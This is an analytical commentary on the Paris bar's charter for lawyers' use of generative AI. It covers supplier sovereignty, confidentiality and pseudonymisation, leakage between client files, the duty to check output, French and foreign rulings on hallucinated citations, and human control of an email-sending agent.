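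All five kept clients' data in the EU but depended in some way on an American company, including the two that used a model from Mistral, a French company.

Using an American host is not in itself illegal. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found that the national health data platform complied with the GDPR while using Microsoft's cloud, as Mahassen and colleagues note. The court relied partly on contractual guarantees, pseudonymisation and the absence of direct transfers of health data to the United States. The state has nevertheless decided to move the platform to the French provider Scaleway from 2027. A law firm might reasonably prefer a European host for its most sensitive files.

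### What the triggers miss

The ownership trigger applies only to exposure that arises after approval. If a firm approved GenIA-L in January with the arrangements shown in the grid, Microsoft's involvement would never trigger an immediate review, because Microsoft was already an American company. If an American company bought a French tool in June, the purchase would trigger an immediate review, even though the two tools might then carry much the same risk.

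This makes sense if the firm considered foreign access laws before approving the tool. The charter doesn't ensure that it did, since ownership isn't on the audit's list of subjects. A firm could fix this by recording, for every approved tool, which companies publish and host it, which subcontractors handle its data, and which countries can give each of them orders. The officer would also need this record to tell whether a later exposure was new.

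The bar went further with its own systems when it voted in September 2026 to drop the Microsoft software behind its ethics database. La Lettre described the database as very sensitive and the vote as a strong message on digital sovereignty. Microsoft has always been an American company, so the bar was acting on an existing exposure, which the charter's trigger doesn't cover. Unlike most law firms, the bar has an IT department that has long built its own software.

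A French supplier may also come under US jurisdiction without a change of ownership if it starts doing substantial business in the United States. None of the triggers clearly covers this.

A new version of the model doesn't by itself trigger an immediate review either. If a supplier replaces the model behind an approved tool with a newer one from the same company, on the same servers and terms, the officer need not look at the change until the annual review unless it affects security, confidentiality or GDPR compliance. This applies even though the tool may now make different mistakes, or be able to search a whole folder instead of reading only one document. Switching from an OpenAI model to a Mistral one, as the publisher of GenIA-L was considering in 2025, could bring in a new subcontractor and so require an immediate review.

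Suppliers update their models so often that a full audit each time would be excessive. A short test on a few questions whose answers the firm already knows would be more proportionate, with a full review if the tool becomes able to act on its own. The firm can add these checks to its version of article 4.

### Whether a small firm can carry out the audit

A firm of three can do part of an audit. It can read the contract, ask where the servers are and who owns them, look for a security certificate such as ISO 27001, and test the tool on invented facts. It can't inspect a data centre or confirm that a supplier deletes prompts. Large firms can't confirm deletion either. The CNB notes that every supplier it examined promised not to reuse data for training, but that such promises are generally impossible to verify and that reading the terms of use is not enough.

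A small firm that doesn't adopt the charter still has to vet suppliers that handle personal data, because Article 28 of the GDPR requires it to choose only those that offer sufficient guarantees. The Ordre des avocats aux Conseils also tells its members to check a tool's confidentiality standards thoroughly before choosing it.

The CNB's grid is the most useful help available. It sets out the criteria and describes each tool's functions, model, hosting, security measures, certificates and price, so a small firm can start with a shortlist and a set of questions. But it relies heavily on what suppliers told the CNB, and some important answers are missing, such as who held the encryption keys for Juri'Predis. The information is also more than twenty months old, so a firm that copied it into an approval file today might be approving a product that has since changed.

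Price is also an obstacle, and the Conseil national des barreaux warned that it could exclude small firms. Collective purchasing can lower it considerably. In the grid, Lexbase's package with AI cost one lawyer €1,395 a year before tax, but €105 per lawyer including tax if a bar subscribed for all its members. The Barreau de Paris's offer of free GenIA-L access ended on 31 December 2025, and those who subscribed by the end of September were offered a negotiated price for 2026.

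FNUJA, the national federation of young lawyers, has also proposed sharing the work of assessment. In *Repenser la gouvernance numérique des avocats* (2026), a motion from its May congress, the federation said that firms struggle to evaluate the guarantees AI suppliers offer and asked the CNB to publish minimum requirements. These would cover secrecy, data sovereignty, hosting, security and the ability to move data between tools or leave a supplier. Suppliers could sign up voluntarily, and the CNB would publish a list of those that did. An observatory would also evaluate tools against public criteria and publish the results.

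The observatory would help small firms more than another checklist, because one competent team could examine a tool once instead of thousands of firms sending the same questionnaire to the same supplier. It is the most valuable part of the proposal, since a list of signatories would mostly record promises. Each firm would still have to decide whether the tool suited its own work.

The Paris bar's strategy contains similar plans, including a list of vetted suppliers subject to regular audits and a network of volunteer lawyers trained to give basic cybersecurity help. The Conseil national des barreaux is also exploring its own tool, a sovereign chatbot for lawyers. Its *Résolution portant sur la poursuite des discussions avec le Legal Data Space* (2026) authorised its leaders in February to continue talks, with the financial terms still to be settled.

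### Models on the firm's own machines

A firm can also avoid the hosting problem by running a model on its own computers. The CNB guide says the only ways to eliminate sovereignty risks are to do this or to anonymise or pseudonymise the data beforehand. When the model runs locally, no outside host holds the documents, so a cloud company can't hand them over under a CLOUD Act order. The nationality of the model's developer matters much less, because the firm can download the model and run it without sending data back to the developer. The guide gives as examples Mistral and Llama, which comes from the American company Meta.

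The main drawback of running a model locally is lower quality. *L'IA du juriste* (Quézel-Ambrunaz, 2026) presents an assistant that runs entirely on a lawyer's computer, but acknowledges that local models are still markedly weaker than the best remote ones. *Un avocat bâtit son propre serveur d'IA* (Vernier, 2026) reports that Nick Mermiges, a family lawyer in South Carolina, estimates that the server he built could replace only 50–60% of his earlier use of language models. The eight second-hand graphics cards alone cost him about $4,800, and he has dealt with a burnt connector, memory errors and breakdowns.

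Large firms can more easily run AI on their own servers, but they may still use online tools. Latham & Watkins, an international law firm, owns AI servers in a rented data centre, and only its staff can access them. Vernier notes that the firm still uses products from OpenAI, Harvey and Microsoft.

The IT engineer Palomba (2026) points out in *IA générative et secret professionnel* that a local model solves only part of the confidentiality problem. Under the charter it still needs approval, and most of the security work in article 10 passes from the supplier to the firm, which must control access, keep logs and install updates. Mermiges's graphics cards date from 2018, and Nvidia will soon stop supporting them in its drivers. A Paris firm that copied his server could be unable to install the security updates that article 10 requires. For most small firms, a carefully chosen European host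 is probably safer than a server that nobody in the office knows how to maintain.

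## What client information may be entered

Several of the charter's articles cover which client information lawyers may enter into a tool their firm has approved, but the articles' wordings conflict.

### Where a prompt goes

The CNB notes in its guide that when a lawyer sends a question to an online chatbot, the company running it keeps and processes the text and any attached documents, and sometimes uses them to improve its models.

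A lawyer who wants to know what a supplier stores has to ask about several kinds of data. The checklist in the Barreau de Paris white paper separates the user's questions, the AI's answers, uploaded files and metadata, such as the user's IP address, location and time of connection. A supplier could delete the first three and still have a record of which lawyer used the tool, when and from where.

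Training on what users enter adds another risk, because a model can memorise fragments of the text and reproduce them for somebody else. Some suppliers let users opt out of training, and the CNB recommends choosing those suppliers. But opting out doesn't necessarily stop the supplier from storing the text, and the text has left the firm either way.

### What secrecy and the GDPR each protect

Professional secrecy covers almost everything a lawyer learns at work. Article 2.2 of the Conseil national des barreaux's *Règlement intérieur national de la profession d'avocat* (RIN, 2026) extends it to advice, interview notes, every document in the file, the client's name and even the lawyer's diary. A prompt that names the client therefore reveals a secret. Porteron's *Le secret professionnel de l'avocat* (2009) explains that carelessness or idle talk is enough for a breach, even if other people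 may already know the information. Revealing a secret can also be a crime, punishable by one year in prison and a €15,000 fine.

Under article 4 of the profession's 2023 code of ethics, which appears in the Conseil national des barreaux's *Rapport sur la nécessité de renforcer le secret professionnel de l’avocat* (2025), neither the client nor any authority can release a lawyer from professional secrecy, except where the law provides for it. So a signed consent form doesn't entitle a lawyer to paste the client's file into a public chatbot.

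The GDPR protects individuals' personal data, whether or not they are clients. It covers data about the opponent, the witnesses and the firm's own staff, but not a company's manufacturing process. Professional secrecy covers that process if the company has told its lawyer about it.

Consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. But clients can't consent for the other people in their file, so a firm will usually need another ground. The firm must also send no more data than the task requires, limit how long anyone keeps the data, and protect them.

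The GDPR has rules for suppliers that process data on a firm's behalf. It is less clear what professional secrecy allows. If the duty of secrecy is absolute, it might bar lawyers from ever sending client information to an outside software company. *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, comes close to that view. It argues that secrecy protects a prompt only if the platform keeps it fully confidential and the lawyer or firm has exclusive control of the platform. It adds that even an anonymised prompt may be risky if the platform might store or share it.

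Applied strictly, the exclusive-control test would also rule out most hosted email and practice-management software, which lawyers use every day. Article 2.3 of the RIN, by contrast, suggests that lawyers may rely on outsiders who accept the duty of professional secrecy. It requires lawyers to make anyone who cooperates with them in their work respect that duty, and holds lawyers answerable for breaches. The article doesn't mention AI suppliers, but the Paris bar evidently thinks that lawyers may use outside tools on documents, since it negotiated offers on several tools that check contracts or correct drafts.

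### The charter's conflicting clauses

Article 2 of the Paris bar's charter defines confidential data as anything covered by professional secrecy, the confidentiality of exchanges between lawyers, trade secrets, the secrecy of criminal investigations or any other legally protected secret. Sensitive data are the GDPR's special categories, which include health, religion and political opinions.

| Clause | Rule |
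|---|---|
| Article 4, second access regime | No confidential or sensitive data in online tools that the firm has neither built nor approved |
| Article 5 | No confidential information in any tool, unless the firm has approved the tool under article 4 |
| Article 6 | No confidential or sensitive information in a system "external to the firm or non-compliant" |
| Article 12 | No information covered by professional secrecy in any system without appropriate safeguards |

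The most serious clash is between articles 5 and 6. Article 5 lets lawyers enter a client's file into a tool that their firm has audited and approved, but article 6 forbids this if the tool comes from an outside supplier, as most legal AI tools do. The "or" in article 6 means that a system only has to be external for the ban to apply. Read literally, the article allows client files only in tools that belong to the firm.

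The better reading is that "external" in article 6 refers to systems the firm has not approved. The literal reading would leave the first access regime with little purpose, because that regime requires the firm to audit tools for confidentiality, which matters most if confidential information is going into them. Articles 8 and 9 also depend on whether the firm has approved a tool, not on who owns it. And the bar's white paper had accepted outside tools with suitable guarantees only nine months earlier. The literal reading does have some support, since a specific prohibition often prevails over a general principle, and a lawyer who obeys article 6 can't breach article 5.

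Articles 4 and 5 also conflict. The second regime lets the AI officer approve an online tool but excludes confidential information, while article 5 seems to allow such information in any approved tool. The two articles are consistent if approval under the second regime is read as covering only work without confidential data. Under the third regime, where the officer decides case by case, each decision should state whether it covers client files.

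Article 12 also requires lawyers to consider what information they are entering, even when the tool is approved. An approved tool may be safe enough for a commercial lease but not for a client's psychiatric report.

On this reading, lawyers may enter confidential information only if the firm has approved the tool for that purpose and its safeguards suit the information. A firm should state this rule explicitly, since its lawyers will sign all four clauses. It could rewrite article 6 to ban entering confidential information into "any system that the firm has not approved for confidential information".

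### The CNB's rule and closed systems

The CNB starts from a stricter position, telling lawyers in its April guide never to give generative AI any data about their cases or clients. This includes names, contact details, financial information, litigation strategy and any detail that could identify a person or company. Lawyers who want help with a document should pseudonymise or anonymise it first. The CNB also accepts "closed" systems, which it describes as tools that firms develop and that can perform every task while respecting secrecy.

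The rule is less absolute than it looks. The CNB's own model clause for fee agreements prohibits sending confidential information to a tool without sufficient guarantees of confidentiality, which implies that a tool with those guarantees may receive it. The 2025 Barreau de Paris guide has the same inconsistency, telling lawyers not to upload personal data but then advising them on which tools to prefer when they can't anonymise it. In both texts, the flat prohibition makes most sense as a warning about public chatbots.

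The ethics committee of the separate bar for France's supreme courts gives a more useful definition of a closed system. Its *Recommandations du collège de déontologie des avocats au Conseil d'Etat* (2026) defines it as one with a space reserved exclusively for the firm, which an outside supplier could provide. Only a closed system may receive material that still identifies the client or the case. But lawyers can ask any AI system an abstract legal question, or have it draft an argument on one, without breaching secrecy.

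The Paris bar's guide gives the best list of what to demand from an outside supplier. The firm's data should stay in an isolated environment, and a technician should check that it does. The supplier should promise confidentiality in the contract, delete the data immediately after use and never reuse it. It should host the data in the European Economic Area or in a country whose data protection the EU recognises as adequate.

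None of this guidance binds Paris lawyers the way the RIN does. A lawyer who puts an unedited file into an approved outside tool complies with article 5 of a signed charter but disregards the CNB's main recommendation, unless the tool counts as closed. If the information later leaked, the client's new lawyer would surely cite the CNB guide.

### Pseudonymisation, anonymisation and re-identification

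To pseudonymise a document, a lawyer replaces the identifying details with substitutes. The CNB suggests fictitious initials or a string of characters for a name, and a town or region for a street address. The firm keeps a list linking the substitutes to the real details, and uses it to put the real details back in the finished work. That list must never be entered into the tool. Because the firm can reverse the process, the pseudonymised document still contains personal data when the firm holds it.

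Anonymisation has to be irreversible, so that nobody can identify the person by any means. The CNB describes two families of techniques:

- randomisation, which makes individual entries less accurate but keeps the overall distribution, for example by swapping dates of birth between people;
- generalisation, which makes entries less precise, for example by giving only the year of birth.

It also advises removing rare values. A person's age normally reveals little, but it can easily identify someone who is over a hundred.

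These techniques suit databases much better than case files. If a firm wants statistics on 500 severance payments, swapping the recipients' dates of birth may do no harm. In a single employment case, a changed date could make a valid claim look out of time, and a salary band is too vague to calculate compensation. A lawyer who still has the original file could also match a detailed summary to it, so case files that lawyers call anonymised are usually only pseudonymised.

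Removing names is often not enough to conceal a client's identity. "The finance director of a listed perfume company in Grasse, dismissed in March after reporting an accounting error" names nobody, but a reader with a search engine could probably find her, because the combination of details may fit only one person. The CNB warns that sums of money, internal project names and even a characteristic way of drafting contracts can identify a client. Document properties may also contain a name, and the supplier knows which lawyer's account sent the prompt. A simple test is to ask a colleague who doesn't know the case to guess the client from the edited text.

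Pseudonymisation can't protect what a client says in a live meeting, because a note-taking tool receives the words as they are spoken, before the lawyer can replace identifying details. The CNB gives this as an example of a task that pseudonymisation doesn't suit. The lawyer can instead use a closed system, take notes by hand and edit them before using an online tool, or transcribe a recording with software on their own computer and then pseudonymise the transcript. The charter permits lawyers to use AI for minutes only if they follow its other rules, so a note-taking tool used in a client meeting needs approval for confidential information.

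### Summarising a dismissal file

An associate wants an AI tool to summarise the file of a client whose employer dismissed her for misconduct after three months of sick leave. The file contains the dismissal letter, payslips, medical certificates, emails that name two colleagues, a settlement offer from the employer's lawyer and the associate's note of the lowest sum the client would accept.

Secrecy covers the whole file. The medical certificates are sensitive data. The two colleagues have no relationship with the firm and haven't agreed to anything. The settlement offer is confidential because it is a letter between lawyers, and article 3 of the RIN doesn't allow anyone to lift that confidentiality.

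The table shows what each text allows her to enter, taking the better reading of the charter.

| Text | Free chatbot | Approved external legal tool | Model on the firm's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Not the file | The file, if the approval covers confidential information | The file, once the firm has approved the tool |
| Barreau de Paris white paper | An edited or abstract version | The file, if she can't anonymise it and the supplier neither keeps the data nor trains on them | The file |
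| CNB guide | A pseudonymised or anonymised version, with the greatest caution | A pseudonymised or anonymised version, unless the system is closed | The file, if the system is closed |
| Collège de déontologie | An anonymised version or an abstract question | The file, if the firm has a space of its own | The file |
| Baker McKenzie | Nothing related to the client | Nothing related to the client, unless the firm alone controls the tool | The file |

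The free chatbot is a poor choice under every text. The charter doesn't mention pseudonymisation, so it is unclear whether a pseudonymised file would still count as confidential data. Even if it wouldn't, article 6 bans tools whose terms or data collection are incompatible with the GDPR, the RIN or the charter. A chatbot that trains on whatever users type could well fall under that ban, and the associate then couldn't use it even for an abstract question. Removing every identifying detail from sixty documents would also probably take her longer than writing the summary.

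She complies with the charter if she enters the unedited file into the approved external tool. It is still safest to replace the names and leave out her note on the settlement. The CNB lists strategy among the things a prompt must not contain, and she can get a summary of the facts without the note. She could also ask the tool a general question, such as whether an employer can dismiss someone for ignoring emails while on sick leave.

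The firm's own server raises the fewest objections, though the firm has to control which of its own people can search the file.

A criminal case would call for more caution. Article 5 of the charter would allow lawyers to enter material covered by the secrecy of the investigation in an approved tool, but the Barreau de Paris guide states that using AI to analyse a pending case can't justify entering or sending such material. A tool that works offline would largely avoid the problem. In 2025 the bar negotiated a free trial of one, Cedie, which analyses criminal files on the lawyer's computer.

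### Using less personal data

Even where the associate may enter the whole file, article 9 of the Barreau de Paris charter requires her to respect data minimisation, the GDPR principle of using only the personal data needed. A chronology needs the dates of her client's sick leave but probably not the diagnosis. It doesn't need the bank details or social security number on the payslips, and she can replace the two names in the emails with "colleague A" and "colleague B". The Collège de déontologie describes this as selecting and "cleaning" the data before use.

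Article 9 also bans uploading personal data to a tool that is "not approved or not secure". This closes a gap in the second access regime, which excludes confidential and sensitive data but doesn't mention ordinary personal data.

Article 9 lists several GDPR principles but leaves out the limit on how long anyone may keep personal data. The list isn't exhaustive, so the limit still applies, but the omission is odd because stored prompts are one of the main risks. The firm should check how long each tool keeps prompts and files, and delete old conversations when it no longer needs them. According to the Collège de déontologie, lawyers who send a tool personal data from a case must tell the client how they use those data. If the tool keeps any of the data, lawyers must tell the client beforehand. An abstract legal question with no facts from the case doesn't seem to fall under the GDPR.

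### Clients' and third parties' intellectual property

Article 8 covers both the material lawyers enter and the output they receive. Before using AI-generated content outside the firm, lawyers must check that they have the right to use, reproduce or distribute it. The article then sets out two "hypotheses". The first concerns clients' rights, especially when a lawyer enters protected documents in an unapproved tool. The second concerns third parties' rights in material that appears in the output, such as text, images or software.

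This part of article 8 is badly drafted. In article 4, "hypothesis" introduces alternatives from which the firm chooses, but here it introduces two situations that can both arise at any firm. A firm that deleted one would lose half the clause. Neither paragraph contains an instruction.

The bar's 2025 guide has a clearer rule. Lawyers must make sure that nobody uses or shares a client's patents, literary or artistic works, or other protected creations without the client's explicit consent, and that these remain the client's exclusive property. With a draft patent application, consent solves the property problem because the client can license its intellectual property. But consent doesn't release the lawyer from secrecy, so the lawyer still can't put the draft into a public chatbot. Disclosing an invention before filing can also prevent the client from getting a patent.

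Much of what lawyers upload belongs to neither them nor their clients. The CNB's examples are the opponent's pleadings, contracts and other people's legal articles. It advises lawyers to check that the terms don't let the supplier take over or reuse what they enter, because lawyers can't transfer rights they don't own. In the dismissal case, the associate couldn't grant a supplier rights over the employer's pleadings.

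### Information leaking between client matters

The charter has no clause on information passing from one client's matter to another's. This can happen between firms, if a supplier trains a model on one firm's prompts and the model reproduces them for another. It can also happen within a single firm, even one that uses no outside supplier. Many legal tools search a store of documents and give the model relevant extracts before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the store contains all the firm's files, an answer for one client may draw on another client's documents.

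Six months after the dismissal case settles, a colleague of the associate might represent another employee of the same company and ask the firm's tool how much the company is likely to pay. The tool finds the first client's settlement and gives him the figure. Porteron notes that lawyers can't use information from one case in another, and the colleague can't tell his client the figure. These limits apply even though the information has stayed within the firm and article 2.3 of the RIN extends professional secrecy to all its lawyers.

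The firm may also have a conflict of interest. Under article 4.1 of the RIN, lawyers can't take on a new client if this would put a former client's secrets at risk, or if their knowledge of the former client's affairs would favour the new one. The rule applies to the whole firm, and also between the firm and its associates' own clients. Lawyers have always had to keep what they remember of old cases to themselves. AI search makes this harder because it can bring up files that nobody on the new case has opened.

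The CNB tells lawyers to ensure that a tool can't reuse data from one case in another, and recommends partitioning data with a secure RAG system. A supplier's promise to separate data may not cover this. When the Paris bar presented Jimini, one of its partner tools, it praised the strict separation of data between firms, but that doesn't by itself separate the data of two clients of the same firm.

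Keeping clients' information separate is harder when a firm trains an in-house model on old files, because the information becomes part of the model and the firm can't easily remove one client's information later. The CNB requires the client's consent for this training. Even with consent, the model's output could reveal the contents of a client's file to a lawyer working for someone else.

Most firms would do better not to train the model on client files, and to give the search tool the same access limits as the files, so that each search covers only the current client's documents. They should also turn off any feature that carries information between conversations, and build a separate library of precedents with client details removed. They can add these rules to article 6, which allows firms to extend the list of prohibited uses.

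## Permitted uses, checking of results and liability

Article 6 of the charter lists what lawyers may and may not do with an AI tool, and articles 5 and 12 require them to check the results.

### Permitted and prohibited uses

The Barreau de Paris permits seven kinds of use, as long as lawyers also comply with the rest of the charter.

| Permitted use | Condition in article 6 |
|---|---|
| Documentary research and organising information | None |
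| Help with drafting, including first drafts and suggested wording | A lawyer revises the whole text |
| Translation | A human always checks it |
| Automated legal monitoring | Reliable sources, and a human analyses the results critically |
| Teaching and training materials | None |
| Help with internal tasks, such as workflows, minutes and summaries | None |
| Informative or educational audio and video | No exposure of client data |

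The right-hand column has some odd gaps. For example, the charter always requires a human check of a translation but sets no specific condition for a summary, which can mislead just as badly. Developpez.com's *Un avocat a été sanctionné pour avoir présenté un faux témoignage* describes how Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in New Mexico, gave ChatGPT a transcript and other documents from a murder case, hoping for an irrefutable summary. ChatGPT invented testimony, and he relied on it in an appeal brief. The state's supreme court fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt. Articles 5 and 12 of the Paris charter would have required him to check the summary anyway, but a lawyer who reads only article 6 could easily think that summaries are safe.

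Article 6 also prohibits lawyers from entering confidential information into unsuitable systems. They may not use tools that the firm hasn't authorised, or whose terms or data practices conflict with the GDPR, the RIN or the charter. Nor may they automate legal analysis that engages the firm's liability "without effective human control". The charter doesn't define "effective", but a partner who approves a twelve-page opinion after twenty seconds has hardly exercised effective control.

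Neither list is exhaustive, and both omit several common tasks, such as estimating a client's chances in court or reviewing contracts in bulk. Article 4 bans any "unauthorised" use, which could mean any use not on the permitted list. It more plausibly means a use that breaks one of the charter's rules, since otherwise there would be little point in calling the list incomplete. A firm can avoid this ambiguity for its most frequent tasks by adding them to the lists.

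Bulk review is the hardest of these to fit into the charter. Suppose a buyer's lawyers run a target company's 2,000 supplier contracts through an AI tool to find those that let the supplier end the contract if the company's ownership changes. The tool flags 140. Article 5 requires lawyers to systematically check what a tool generates, which, read literally, means opening all 2,000. If they open only the 140, they will find the contracts flagged by mistake but none of those the tool missed.

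They could also read a random sample of the other 1,860. If they read 150 and find no missed clause, they can be about 95% confident that the tool missed a clause in fewer than 2% of the contracts, which could still be up to 37 contracts. That may be acceptable for stationery suppliers but not for the company's only source of a key component. The charter doesn't mention sampling, so the firm should decide when to allow it and agree the level of checking with the client.

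### What a lawyer has to check

Under article 5, lawyers must check that AI output is accurate, relevant and lawful. Article 12 requires this check before anyone uses the content or sends it to a client, a court or the other side. Article 12 replaces "lawful" with "reliable", probably by accident, and the wider list in article 5 still applies.

Because a wrong answer can read as confidently as a right one, the lawyer has to look outside the text. For a court decision, that means:

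1. finding the decision in an official or otherwise trusted database;
2. comparing the court, date and case number;
3. reading the passage that the tool quotes or summarises;
4. deciding whether it supports the argument;
5. looking for later decisions or legislation that have overtaken it.

A link to the source makes the first three steps much faster but doesn't help much with the last two. The CNB guide tells lawyers to look for tools that provide such links.

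Checking citations doesn't catch every error. The Conseil consultatif conjoint, a joint advisory body of judges and lawyers, warns in *Intelligence artificielle générative et vigilance déontologique* that generative AI favours majority reasoning and hides minority views. A memo can cite every source correctly and still omit the client's best argument, so lawyers still need to do some research of their own on the points that decide a case. The same body expects lawyers to be able to explain to a client or a court any reasoning they developed with AI, which is a good test of whether they have understood it.

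The wording of a question also affects the answer. According to Article 5, a system may adapt its answer to the user's profile and to the material it receives, and the CNB warns that systems tend to confirm what users expect. A lawyer who asks why a notice period was too short will probably get reasons why it was, so asking why it was long enough is a useful check before relying on the answer.

Article 12 places the duty to check results on "each user", so if an associate pastes AI research into a memo and a partner uses the memo in a letter, both have to check the research. But the partner may not know which paragraphs came from the tool, because the charter doesn't require lawyers to mark them for colleagues. A short note at the top of the memo, naming the tool and the person who checked the sources, would solve this.

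Clients can also bring AI-generated material to their lawyers. Morgan Lewis' *The Risks of Hallucinations and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no French case on evidence faked with AI as of March. It pointed to the Dawes case, in which a client seeking an acquittal gave his lawyers a false document. Courts in Paris acquitted the lawyers of complicity in 2023 and again on appeal in 2025. The charter was evidently written with lawyers' own prompts in mind and gives no advice on spotting a client's fake invoice or recording.

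### Périgueux, Orléans and Bordeaux

Three French courts reminded lawyers of the need to check citations in the winter before the Paris vote.

The first was the judicial court of Périgueux, on 18 December 2025, in a case against a family benefits office. The claimant had cited decisions without producing copies, and the court said they did not seem to match any published decisions. One of the appeal numbers, for example, belonged to a Cour de cassation judgment of 24 May 2018. The court invited the claimant and his lawyer to make sure in future that references found through search engines or AI were not "hallucinations".

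Fidal's *Newsletter #169* (2026) numbers this ruling 25/00509, while the CNB and Morgan Lewis number it 23/00452. The date and the quoted passage match, so it is the same ruling. A wrong number alone doesn't prove that somebody used AI, since bad references existed long before it.

On 29 December, the administrative court of Orléans found several kinds of error in a lawyer's citations in a case about a house arrest order. Some case numbers matched no decision, and others didn't match the dates given. The lawyer had also cited a 2013 decision of the Conseil d'État on a house arrest issue that the decision did not deal with. Checking only that the decision existed would not have caught this error. The court criticised the lawyer but not the client.

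The urgent-applications judge at the administrative court of appeal in Bordeaux reused the Orléans wording on 26 February 2026. Fidal quotes six decisions from the judge's list of faulty references, including two attributed to the Conseil d'État that do not exist. The judge again told the lawyer to check future references.

None of the three courts fined the lawyer. The Orléans and Bordeaux warnings cover references found "by any means whatsoever", so neither court needed to establish that the lawyer had used AI. This is the right approach, and article 12 of the charter is consistent with it. A lawyer who cites a decision has to check it first, whether it came from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

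### Rennes and other AI-drafted claims

A ruling from the administrative court of Rennes on 28 January 2026 has little to do with invented citations, although it often appears alongside these three. The court rejected a claim because none of its arguments had enough detail for a judge to assess them, and remarked in passing that the claimant had obviously used generative AI to write the claim. The court relied on a provision of the code of administrative justice that applies to vague claims, so a claim written without AI would also have failed if it had the same defects.

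Two days later, the same court rejected another AI-drafted claim for lack of jurisdiction. In December 2025, the administrative court of Grenoble had complained about two AI-drafted filings, one for being unclear, but according to Morgan Lewis this did not influence the outcome. Claimants don't always need a lawyer in these courts. Judges have sometimes been gentler with people who had nobody to check their documents, Morgan Lewis notes, but a lawyer can't expect the same patience.

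### What sanctions are available

As of 18 March 2026, French courts had not sanctioned any lawyer for relying on AI hallucinations, according to Morgan Lewis. Vincent Fauchoux, of the firm DDG, expects that judges could strike out or disregard the filing, impose a civil fine under article 32-1 of the code of civil procedure, or refer the lawyer for discipline. The fine is a poor fit because article 32-1 is aimed at people who bring abusive or delaying proceedings. It would normally fall on the client, who may not have known that the citations were false.

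Disciplinary action is more suitable because it applies to the lawyer's own conduct. The CNB guide warns that lawyers who use AI content without proper checks risk disciplinary proceedings and civil liability.

The high court of the Canary Islands, in Spain, has already gone further. In February 2026, it fined a lawyer €420 for citing non-existent judgments and sent the file to the lawyer's bar association, according to La Voz de Lanzarote's *Lawyer who cited non-existent sentences made by Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

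American judges are harsher, partly because Rule 11, a federal procedural rule, lets them sanction lawyers directly and hold their firms jointly liable. According to a database of rulings on AI hallucinations kept by the Paris-based researcher Damien Charlotin, a federal appeals court in April disqualified a lawyer from *United States v. Farris*, refused to pay for the work already done and referred the matter to the bar. Konnath (2026), in *Calif. Atty Agrees To Discipline From State Bar Over AI Errors*, reports that a Los Angeles lawyer accepted discipline from the state bar in February over invented quotations in appeal briefs.

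French courts are unlikely to impose penalties as large as American ones soon, because their rules differ. But a judge who has read the Périgueux, Orléans and Bordeaux decisions will find it harder to treat the next lawyer's mistake as innocent and unforeseen. Fidal also thinks the growing number of cases may make French courts stricter.

### How errors get past readers

The number of recorded cases is rising quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions in Charlotin's database at the end of December 2025, about 90% from that year. By early May 2026 the database held 1,398. Some of the increase may come from better detection, because judges now know what to look for and more people send in examples.

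Lawyers account for a minority of the latest cases. Among the 50 most recent entries in early May, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. The other four involved a prosecutor, an arbitrator and two judges.

Several of the lawyers had used specialist legal products rather than a general chatbot. Charlotin lists the tool in the *Farris* case as Westlaw CoCounsel. Other entries from April list CoCounsel again and two LexisNexis products, one of them in a case with seven invented decisions. The CNB sensibly recommends specialist tools because their databases are more reliable, but lawyers who use them still need to check the results.

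These are counts of rulings, so they can't give an error rate for any tool. Nobody knows how many accurate filings lawyers prepared with CoCounsel, or how many false citations judges missed. A firm that wants an error rate for its own work has to run its own tests of the tool, as the CNB advises.

Even a low error rate matters in a long document. Suppose a tool gets one citation in fifty wrong, and the errors are independent. A brief with thirty citations then has a 45% chance of containing at least one wrong citation. If the lawyer's check catches nine errors out of ten, the chance falls to about 6%. Both rates are invented, but they show how a busy litigation team can still make embarrassing errors several times a year with a tool that seems almost always right.

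The court cases show false citations getting past several trained readers in a row, but they include only the failures, so they can't settle how well people catch these errors either. The CNB guide mentions a ten-page filing in Los Angeles with nine errors, for which a judge fined two law firms a total of $31,000. In a Georgia case from May 2026, Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge as having relied on false citations. The state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order. A court in Québec annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist.

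According to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, American judges have criticised lawyers for failing to spot fake citations in the other side's filings, and in at least two cases refused to award those lawyers fees or other relief. The charter covers only AI content that its signatories use themselves, but a careful lawyer would check the opponent's citations anyway, since an argument that relies on a nonexistent decision is easy to rebut.

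AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft of an American lawyer's brief. The lawyer asked Claude, the AI model he was using, to correct them, and filed the new version without reading it. The judge then found seven more false or misleading quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

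The first check had worked, but the mistake was to assume that it still covered the text after the tool had rewritten it. Article 12 requires a check before any use of AI content, which must mean a check of the version the lawyer files. After any further AI edit, even one that only shortens the text, somebody should check the citations and quotations again.

Using a second AI tool to look for errors is reasonable as an extra step. Charlotin is testing one of his own, but he told AFP that he can't guarantee it won't make mistakes and that lawyers still have to adapt their checks to the task.

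### An agent that researches, drafts and emails advice

The charter defines agentic AI as working without human intervention at each step, yet article 5 expressly covers it and requires "systematic" human control. This requirement is compatible with the definition if a person has to intervene only at certain points. If control meant approving each search and click, no firm could use an agent as the charter defines it.

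For example, a client that imports kitchen equipment wants to drop its distributor of ten years with three months' notice. French law penalises ending an established commercial relationship too abruptly. An associate tells an AI agent to read the file, research the question, write the advice and email it to the client by six o'clock.

| Step | Does the charter require a person? | What it leaves open |
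|---|---|---|
| Opening the client's file | Not at this step, if the firm has approved the agent for confidential information | Which folders the agent may open |
| Searching databases and the web | No | Whether search terms may include facts from the file |
| Choosing decisions and reaching a view | Yes, before a lawyer relies on the result | Whether the agent may build on its own unchecked research |
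| Writing the advice | Yes, a lawyer must revise all of it | How the lawyer shows that this happened |
| Emailing the advice | Yes, before it goes out | Whether the agent should be able to send email at all |

The firmest limit on the agent is that it must not send advice before the associate has checked it. If it does, she has breached article 12, even if the advice is correct. A setting that sends the email after ten minutes unless she objects wouldn't be enough, because not objecting isn't the same as checking. The simplest solution is to let the agent save emails as drafts but not send them.

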